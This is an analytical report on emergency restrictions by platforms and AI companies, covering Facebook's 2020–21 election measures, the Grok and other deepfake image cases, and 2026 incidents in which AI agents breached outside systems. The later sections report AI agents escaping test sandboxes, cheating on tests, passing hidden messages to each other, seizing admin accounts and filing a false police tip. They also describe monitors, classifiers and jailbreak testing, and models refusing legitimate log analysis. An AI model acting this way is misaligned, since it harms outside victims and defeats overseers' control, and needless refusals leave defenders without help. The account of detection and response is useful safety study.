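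Calm was returning, but Facebook's measure of violent content poorly reflected what was happening in its groups. Trump's supporters had created the first "Stop the Steal" group on 4 November to spread the false claim that Democrats had stolen the election. It gained 361,292 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it over calls for violence. By the end of November users had created 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43. Most of the others stayed up because Facebook had no rule against falsely calling the election illegitimate, so moderators had to wait for a group to break some other rule often enough. Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the problem. He later wrote that Rosen had refused, saying that even studying it would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

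### 6 January 2021

Rioters entered the Capitol in Washington shortly after 2 pm. Users reported posts inciting violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to ABC News' *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Facebook's managers held emergency meetings and approved further measures that day, according to an internal document titled "Capitol Protest BTG Response", which Riley (2021) cited in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*.

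That evening, Rosen and Bickert (2021) said in *Our Response to the Violence in Washington* that the company was keeping its ban on recommending political groups. It was also requiring more group administrators to approve posts, turning off comments in groups where hate speech or incitement was rising, and using AI to down-rank probable violations. It had used versions of the last two measures in the autumn and then lifted them.

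Having a list ready saved time, but some of the measures didn't work as planned. The block on renaming groups, which Facebook had lifted by mistake, was only partly in force because of technical glitches, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The extra weight for reliable news did not return until a week after the attack. Employees also had to write new filters for the false claims that left-wing activists had carried out the attack and that Trump had invoked the Insurrection Act, which allows a president to use troops against unrest. They exempted posts containing phrases such as "MAGA losers", which usually came from people condemning the rioters. They counted "he signed the Insurrection Act" as misinformation but allowed predictions that he would sign it.

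Facebook lifted most of the revived measures between late January and April. In February its Growth team "urgently" asked to end all the emergency limits on groups. An internal assessment had found that lower invitation limits cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and people joining groups by 3% to 5%, without a statistically significant improvement in the outcomes that staff cared about most. According to the assessment, the limit had also slowed hundreds of people inviting others to the first Stop the Steal group. Facebook decided to keep invitation limits for emergencies, and made its bans on recommending new and political groups permanent.

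### Did Facebook lift the measures too early?

Haugen said on *60 Minutes* that Facebook had turned its protections off after the election "to prioritize growth over safety". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* reported that an internal spreadsheet listed as many as 22 measures as rolled back at some point after the election. The committee staff's draft gives a figure of 34 or more. The spreadsheet concerned the company's response to the attack, so it probably covered only some of the 63 measures on the full list.

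In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one part of a much larger effort. He wrote that the company had turned some measures off gradually as warning signs faded, and had left many in place until Joe Biden took office on 20 January. He argued that the rioters and the people who had incited them were responsible. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, later published a rule for ending temporary measures.

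The committee's staff published start and end dates for twelve selected measures, and these dates partly support both sides. Facebook never lifted three of the measures, and it kept a weaker version of a fourth. It had switched off the other eight by 10 December, but it restored seven of them in some form after the attack. Stone's statement that "the measures we did need remained in place well into February" is misleading. The extra weight for reliable news did end in mid-February, but it had earlier been off for more than a month, including on 6 January.

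Sources also disagree about the invitation limit. Michigan Public reported that Facebook had kept it after the election, while the committee's staff wrote that the 100-a-day limit ended on 16 December. The staff's date is probably right, because it comes from Facebook's log and a company briefing.

The invitation limit is Haugen's best evidence that growth mattered, since the committee's staff say Facebook lifted it because it badly hurt the growth of groups. The evidence for the wider claim is thinner. In Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, former investigators write that they had expected to find companies protecting their profits but found little direct evidence of it in this election. Staff who wanted stronger action more often faced political objections, because measures against misinformation tended to affect right-wing publishers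 more. Roose and colleagues reported that policy executives had vetoed one proposed tool for this reason, though Rosen denied it.

Nobody can say whether keeping the measures would have prevented the attack. Ciaran O'Connor, an analyst at ISD, told ABC News that keeping them might have prevented some of the extremism seen that day. Facebook said that stricter controls would not have helped. Neither offered a way to test the claim. The committee staff concluded in their draft that "the world will never know" what political conversations would have looked like with the measures in place.

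There are reasons to doubt that the effect would have been large. Much of the Stop the Steal groups' growth came in November, when the invitation limit was in effect. An internal Facebook report, which BuzzFeed News published in full, found that 67% of the people who joined the groups did so through invitations, and that 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. The limits slowed these inviters "only to a certain extent", and some used several accounts to get around them. The other third of members joined without an invitation. Supporters also heard the same claims on television, on other websites and from the president.

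In January 2021, however, Facebook restricted groups that people were joining in large numbers after it had removed their previous ones. According to the same report, this helped stop Patriot Party, a movement that grew out of Stop the Steal, before it could spread widely. But Patriot Party also lacked the famous backers that Stop the Steal had, so the restrictions may be only part of the reason.

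According to this report, the movements that denied the election result "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection", and Facebook failed to stop them from growing on its service. Michigan Public applied the quoted words to Facebook itself, writing that the company had acknowledged helping to incite the insurrection.

Facebook's decision to lift the measures in early December is easier to defend than its failure to restore more of them in January. On 19 December, three days after the company lifted the invitation limit, Trump called his supporters to Washington for 6 January and promised that the protest would "be wild". Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee that he began seeing "really concerning" signs immediately after New Year. On 5 January he asked for a crisis centre to be ready the next day. The certification of a presidential election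 also met the test Facebook had applied to Georgia, because it was a national event. Few people expected an attack on that scale, and the committee's staff found no clear warnings from law enforcement to the companies. But Facebook had already built and used the measures, and restoring the main ones for a few days would have done the company little harm.

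## How did AI companies restrict image tools used against real people?

Facebook's emergency measures slowed the spread of things people had written or filmed. When people use an AI tool to make degrading fake pictures of someone, the company that runs the tool can also stop it from making them. Companies have done this several times since 2024, some much faster and more thoroughly than others.

### Taylor Swift, January 2024

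In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. On 27 January, about three days after the images began to spread, X blocked searches for Swift's name. It called the block temporary and lifted it two days later.

This measure was crude because it hid news about Swift and messages from fans defending her, yet people could still come across the images in their feeds. However, X could impose it without first building software to recognise the images.

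The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members were making such pictures with Designer, an image generator from Microsoft. Microsoft said it had not managed to reproduce the images, but it tightened Designer's safeguards within days. The change could make new images harder to produce, but Microsoft could not recall existing copies. X's earlier intervention could make those copies harder to find, but X had no control over what people made with Designer.

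### Grok, January 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, controlled both the Grok chatbot, which made the images, and X, where they were posted. It had bought X in March 2025. Users could reply to anyone's photo on X and ask the Grok account to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread, whereas users of other image generators have to share the images themselves.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photos. By early January, Grok's account was posting about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to a researcher's estimate cited in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). Many victims said that X did not answer their reports and that the images stayed up. Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone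 who uploaded it, but this warning did not change the tool.

Officials were already involved by then. On 2 January two French members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, reported the images to prosecutors, who added them to an existing investigation of X, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.

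The first restriction came on 9 January, when X users began receiving replies from Grok stating that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Most users could therefore no longer request images in public replies. The argument for the limit was that the police could find subscribers more easily because X has their card details. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this was unconvincing because users can give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying offenders afterwards does not stop the model from making the images. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. A spokesperson for the UK prime minister said the change turned the making of unlawful images "into a premium service".

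These criticisms are mostly right, since willingness to pay for a subscription is poor evidence of what someone intends to do with it. But the limit probably did some good, because it removed most users from the one route that automatically published each picture under the victim's own photo.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). The same day, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

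Hours later, X announced two further measures, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The first stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and applied to all users, including subscribers. The second, a geoblock, stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.

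A geoblock suits a company that mainly wants to avoid breaking a country's law, but it leaves some of the people pictured unprotected. For example, it doesn't protect a woman in London if the user who targets her is in a country without such a law.

The block also didn't fully work where it applied. In the UK, Grok could now refuse such requests, but TechSpot reports that journalists at The Verge, using free accounts there, could still undress real women in photos and put them in sexualised poses. On the day of the announcement, Musk had publicly invited people to try to break Grok's image moderation. Companies often pay testers to do this, but normally before release, or at least where failures don't produce sexual images of strangers.

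### One capability, several routes

Much of the trouble arose because people could reach the same image tools in several ways. The restriction of 9 January covered only requests to the Grok account in public replies. People could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or in its mobile app by pressing and holding an image. The separate Grok app also still made pictures for users without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

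| Route to Grok's image tools | After 9 January | After 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public reply to the Grok account on X | Subscribers only | Subscribers only; X said it had blocked undressing edits for everyone |
| Editing on X's website | Open to all | Geoblocked in some countries, but The Verge could still make such images in the UK |
| Editing in X's mobile app | Open to all | The same |
| Grok's own app and website | Open to all | Outside the two measures that X announced for its own service; free Grok accounts still worked in The Verge's UK tests |

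Each route sends a picture and an instruction to an image model and returns the result. A check in the software behind the reply account misses requests from the mobile app, but a single change covers every route if the check is directly in front of the model or inspects every picture that comes out. Outsiders do not know how xAI arranged its systems, but the routes that stayed open suggest that different routes had separate checks.

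Another advantage of checking the finished picture is that the filter only has to detect what the picture shows. A filter on requests has to detect every way of asking for the same thing, and users can try as many as they like. Checking pictures will still produce some false positives, such as a shop's edits to photos of its own swimwear models, but these seem acceptable when people are using the tool to make large numbers of sexual images of children.

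A company needs a list of every route to a risky capability before an incident begins. X does not seem to have treated Grok as part of its own risks. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the dangers of their services each year. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would help explain why the fixes were piecemeal.

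Closing every route would still have left the existing images online. In late January, 35 US attorneys general told xAI that its changes were not enough, according to MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026). They wanted xAI to remove the images Grok had already produced and to let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. The second demand would have helped people unaware of the problem only if X had blocked these edits by default.

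In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The discovery shows that xAI had not properly searched its own site in the five months since January, but it doesn't prove that Grok was still making such pictures, because people could have made some of them before then.

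### Where the investigations stand

Nearly eleven months after X's second round of restrictions, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision on Grok.

Ofcom's case is still open. In February the regulator concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, because UK law covers only some kinds of chatbot. It could therefore pursue X over Grok's public posts but not xAI over the standalone app. That month it also announced an audit in which its researchers would use X and Grok through Ofcom-controlled accounts. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints about it. It had found that users could reach some pornography on X without proving their age,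 but X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding against X.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. A Commission official said X's new measures had not been convincing, according to *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*, a page from the business and human rights group BHRRC. The investigation was still undecided on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that the ban will help much if regulators do not enforce existing law. The worry is fair, given that child sexual abuse images are among the least disputed categories of illegal content.

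French authorities have gone further. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, and Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. In May prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). They asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and several companies under formal investigation, a step in French law that comes well before any trial. The case covers allegations about X's algorithms and data as well as Grok.

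In the United States, Bonta sent xAI a cease and desist letter on 16 January, and the city of Baltimore sued in March. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI in February, and Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against the company over Grok. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation under its consumer protection law (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*).

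SpaceX says the users responsible deliberately broke its terms of service and worked aggressively to get past its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). This may be true of some pictures from after 14 January, but it is hard to reconcile with Kapoor's account of the weeks before, when users got explicit images with a simple request of a few words.

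Most of the investigations' effect so far has come from their opening. X imposed its wider block two days after Ofcom began its case and within hours of California's announcement. Nobody outside the company can be sure which pressure mattered most, because Musk also faced blocks by two countries and a call by three US senators for Apple and Google to remove his apps.

### Sora and Martin Luther King Jr., October 2025

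OpenAI had faced a smaller version of the problem a few months earlier. On 30 September 2025 it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. Living people had to consent before others could use their likeness, but the rule did not cover historical figures. Users soon made videos that mocked Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop.

On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos depicting King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting such people but that their families should ultimately have control. Representatives of other public figures could also ask OpenAI to exclude those figures.

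The pause had little effect on other users, because it covered only King's likeness and left students and satirists free to depict other historical figures. But it put the work on families, since OpenAI's offer helped only those who asked. King's estate is well organised and has long experience of defending his image, while the descendants of a less famous person may not know that the videos exist.

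### Muse Image, July 2026

Meta, the owner of Instagram, backed down faster. In July 2026 it released Muse Image, its first image generator inside its AI assistant. Users could mention any public Instagram account in a request, and the tool would use that account's photos as a reference for a new picture. Meta included all public accounts by default, so people who objected had to find the setting and opt out.

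Instagram users began posting warnings and instructions for opting out. On 10 July, less than a week after the launch, Meta removed the feature but kept the rest of Muse Image. The company said the feature "missed the mark, so it's no longer available", according to KIRO 7's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026).

Meta said it was removing the function rather than pausing it, so this is a borderline case of an emergency intervention. The complaints were also mainly about privacy and possible misuse, whereas victims in the Grok case had already seen the pictures. The comparison is still useful because the function was new and Meta could remove it without changing anything else. The removal took away a convenient way to make fakes from other people's accounts, but anyone can still save a public photo and upload it to another company's image tool.

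### How the cases compare

The times below are measured from product launch for Sora and Muse Image, and from the first clear sign of abuse or official complaint for the others.

| Case | Time to first restriction | How complete it was | Who forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift: X | About three days | Hid search results, but the images could still appear elsewhere on X | Fans and the press |
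| Taylor Swift: Microsoft | Within about five days | Tightened one generator; existing copies stayed online | Reporting by 404 Media |
| Sora: OpenAI | 16 days after launch | One person's likeness | King's family and estate |
| Grok: X and xAI | Seven days after the French complaint; 12 days to the block for all users | Left other routes open, and reporters could still make the images | Governments and regulators, after public outcry |
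| Muse Image: Meta | Less than a week after launch | Removed the whole function | Instagram users and other critics |

In all of these cases, outsiders raised the alarm before the company restricted anything. That is a poor record of detection, especially for Grok, whose account posted the images publicly on a network with the same owner.

The cases are too few and too different to prove what makes a company act well. The amount of pressure does not explain much, since Musk's companies faced far more of it than Meta but did a less complete job. Product design probably explains more. Meta could remove a single, newly added function, while xAI had built image editing into several products and had promoted Grok's permissiveness, including a "Spicy Mode", as an attraction. xAI could have switched off all editing of photos of people, everywhere it was offered, until it had a working filter. Many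 harmless users would have temporarily lost a feature, and xAI would have had to give up something it was selling.

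## How did AI laboratories respond to cyberattacks carried out with or by their models?

Anyone who sees a fake picture can report it, but hackers try to stay hidden, and their victims may not know about an attack for months. The company whose model does the hacking may therefore be the only one able to notice.

When people outside an AI company use its model to break into computers, that is misuse, and the company can remove them. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also found that their own AI agents (programs built on a model that carry out long tasks largely on their own) had attacked outsiders during tests. Nobody was misusing the models, so there was no account to ban. These cases are still relevant here because the company also has to notice that a system is doing harm and stop it quickly. That should be easier in these cases, since the company controls every copy of the model and doesn't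 have to cut off any customers.

### An espionage campaign, September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld (2025) reported that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group manipulated Claude Code into doing 80–90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

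*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic responded to one such attack. The company spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and shared information with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting hacking, and it disclosed the campaign publicly in November.

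This intervention was very narrow and, unlike Twitter's 2020 freeze, did not disrupt ordinary users. Its weakness was how long it took. The attackers' software made several requests a second at its busiest, so an account left open for another day could do a lot of damage. Investigators sometimes have a good reason to wait, since watching an attacker can reveal more accounts and victims. Outsiders can't judge whether waiting was worth it here without knowing what the attackers achieved during the ten days.

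Anthropic now covers many cases of misuse in a single report. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, attaches one of Anthropic's labels for such groups to the 2025 report and 37 to Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. The two numbers do not measure growth, because the first report was about a single campaign and the second was a survey. But a company dealing with dozens of groups can't have its best people spend ten days investigating each one, so it has to automate more of the work.

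### When is banning accounts enough?

A ban stops an attacker only until they open another account. In a hypothetical case where an operator takes ten days to find each account and the attacker takes one day to open another, the attacker is active for ten days out of every eleven. If the operator finds each account within an hour, the attacker is active for only one hour in 25. Faster detection therefore helps more than a stricter ban, unless the operator can also make it hard for the attacker to return.

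Bans are enough only if the problem is a particular group. The espionage campaign needed skilled people to choose targets and direct the work, so few other customers could have copied it quickly. But if a simple jailbreak becomes known, banning the first people to use it doesn't stop others from using it. The operator then has to restrict the capability itself, with a classifier or, in extreme cases, by withdrawing the model, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. The operator also has to restrict the capability if a single successful attack would do intolerable harm, because a ban comes only after the misuse.

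Restricting a model's hacking skills also hurts defenders, who need the same skills. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Tom's Hardware reported that Hugging Face asked Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model to analyse the logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can download it too, so in this case the restriction hindered the victim while leaving attackers with an alternative.

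One remedy is to give known defenders more access than other customers. OpenAI, which had been the attacker, added Hugging Face to a programme of this kind after the attack, but a victim needs such access beforehand.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. It tested their hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to find out the most the research models could do. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access.

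The models got out of their test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's technical report adds that they downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in. The table combines the two accounts.

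| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or see why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
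| 5 July | A shared internal service had failed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Opened a security incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs the same day |
| 20 July | Files that the agents had stored outside the company contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running at all |

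The staff on call on 27 June probably had an understandable reason to let the run continue. ExploitGym has models hack things, so an alarm about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. For the same reason, the alarm is nearly useless unless someone has decided beforehand what the agents may access. Scanning the company's own network was outside the task, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

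The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and they treated it roughly like any other compromised server, closing the holes they had found and putting a rebuilt service back into use. That fixed the software, but the agents were as capable and persistent as before. Their 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

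OpenAI could have kept the hacking tests off until someone understood why the agents had behaved this way. That would have delayed some research by days or perhaps weeks, without any customer noticing.

### From the alert to the quarantine

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine hosting the internal service. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 places where the agents had been leaving messages.

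None of this helped Hugging Face, where the agents' break-in was over by 13 July. Hugging Face had contained it without knowing who was responsible. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The companies compared their findings on 20 July. Two of the credentials in the agents' files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

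OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the incident on 21 July. It had not made the connection until 20 July, and it told Hugging Face the same day. Its main failure was taking so long to notice. A Tom's Hardware headline said the company had taken ten days to tell Hugging Face, which is about right counting from the break-in but makes OpenAI look more secretive than it seems to have been.

OpenAI then quarantined the research model that had done most of the damage by locking away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. Four days later it found another saved version from the same family, still in light use, and shut that down too. OpenAI had missed copies, much as xAI had left open several routes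 to Grok's image tools. It took OpenAI ten days from the first alert to find them all, even though the model had never left the company.

A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part in the attack. OpenAI kept selling the ordinary version, arguing that customers get a different system. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around the public product made a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. This figure is the company's own and dates from after the event, but the distinction between the two systems is sensible, and withdrawing the product would have punished many people for a fault in a test.

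The pause in training extended beyond the quarantined model. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, although none of them had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reviewed its records and found that cheating became more common during the research model's training, and that agents were sometimes rewarded for it. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about as common overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. Quarantining one model would not have stopped the next from learning the same behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming.

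### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and somebody had mistakenly connected them to the real internet while Claude was told that it was in a simulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in one case, harmful software Claude had published was available for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. None of the victims had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

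Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. It missed a fourth, a January break-in that went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light in August while staff were collecting records for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found nothing else as serious.

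Anthropic added restrictions in steps. It first paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests, along with some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also built a classifier to watch for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

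On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effect.

The best known of these incidents involved a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings. It filled in the tip form, writing that it might have seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia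 Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though the notification actually came 81 days after the tip. They have a good case, because Anthropic played no part in preventing harm. If the form had gone straight to a detective, there would have been time to follow up the false lead before Anthropic reported it.

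Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a blunt measure, because customers use Claude on the live web and tests on saved or simulated pages will probably miss some of what it does there. But the narrower measures taken over the summer had concentrated on hacking tests, and the false tip came from an ordinary web-browsing exercise. Turning off internet access in every test makes sense if a company doesn't know which one will go wrong next.

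### Why didn't the early signals lead to action?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI attributed this mostly to poor communication. One team knew in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and getting online, but the leaders who dealt with the July incident did not know this.

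This is true, but OpenAI's technical report shows that it was not the whole problem. The responders of 27 June had also found out about the messages, eight days before the security incident opened. People who handle alerts therefore already knew, but their knowledge did not affect the decision to restart the tests. This was probably because each group saw only its own kind of problem: security engineers saw a compromised server in a research network, and researchers saw a model cheating on a test, which is common. The situation looked like an emergency only when someone considered both problems together and asked what the agents would do next, and apparently nobody had that job.

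OpenAI's monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works, already existed in July but were not running on these tests. OpenAI has since connected its monitoring to automatic alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

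There are two reasons to discount this a little. First, OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this exact behaviour, so they should be good at recognising it. Second, an alert is only useful if the person who receives it stops the run. On 27 June, someone investigated the alert competently, but the run continued.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident that month. On 25 July it began a hacking test in which agents from two companies used real outside services without permission. OpenAI (2026) reported that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and had stopped the related tests and isolated the machines about an hour later. OpenAI had taken five and a half hours just to begin containing its own incident. The institute may have had an easier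 job because it had fewer machines to deal with and OpenAI had issued a public warning a week earlier.

Once staff had decided to stop something, they could usually begin within hours, but noticing the problem and deciding to act took days, weeks or, at Anthropic, months. This delay is a good argument for systems like Anthropic's new classifier, which ends the task first and tells a person afterwards. Such a classifier will sometimes stop a harmless run. In a product, that mistake disrupts a customer's work, but in an internal test the company loses only some of its own research time, so it can make the classifier far more sensitive than it would for the public.

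## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn worldwide, and how did it return?

No customer lost anything when OpenAI stopped its hacking tests, but stopping a model that people are already using is much more disruptive. On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off worldwide, along with a less restricted version called Claude Mythos 5. It did this to comply with a US government order, although the order did not stop Americans in the United States from using either model.

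| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
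| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the problem look small.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. It thought the model too useful to hackers for general release without stronger safeguards. In June the Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, which answers their questions about hacking. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. These requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said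 at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break these safeguards in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws. They found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It also began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

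Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that it considered harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Classifiers make mistakes near the line between what they block and what they allow, so if Anthropic drew that line exactly where requests become dangerous, some dangerous ones would get through. It draws the line further towards the harmless end, so that most requests that get through by mistake could have done little damage. Fable's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

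After the model returned, Anthropic described what the cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
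| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will happen |

When safeguards have a wide margin, people can get past them without obtaining anything dangerous. An outside observer who sees the model do something it had just refused to do will struggle to tell from this alone how serious the bypass is. Much of the argument in June was about that question.

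### Amazon's report and the hours before the order

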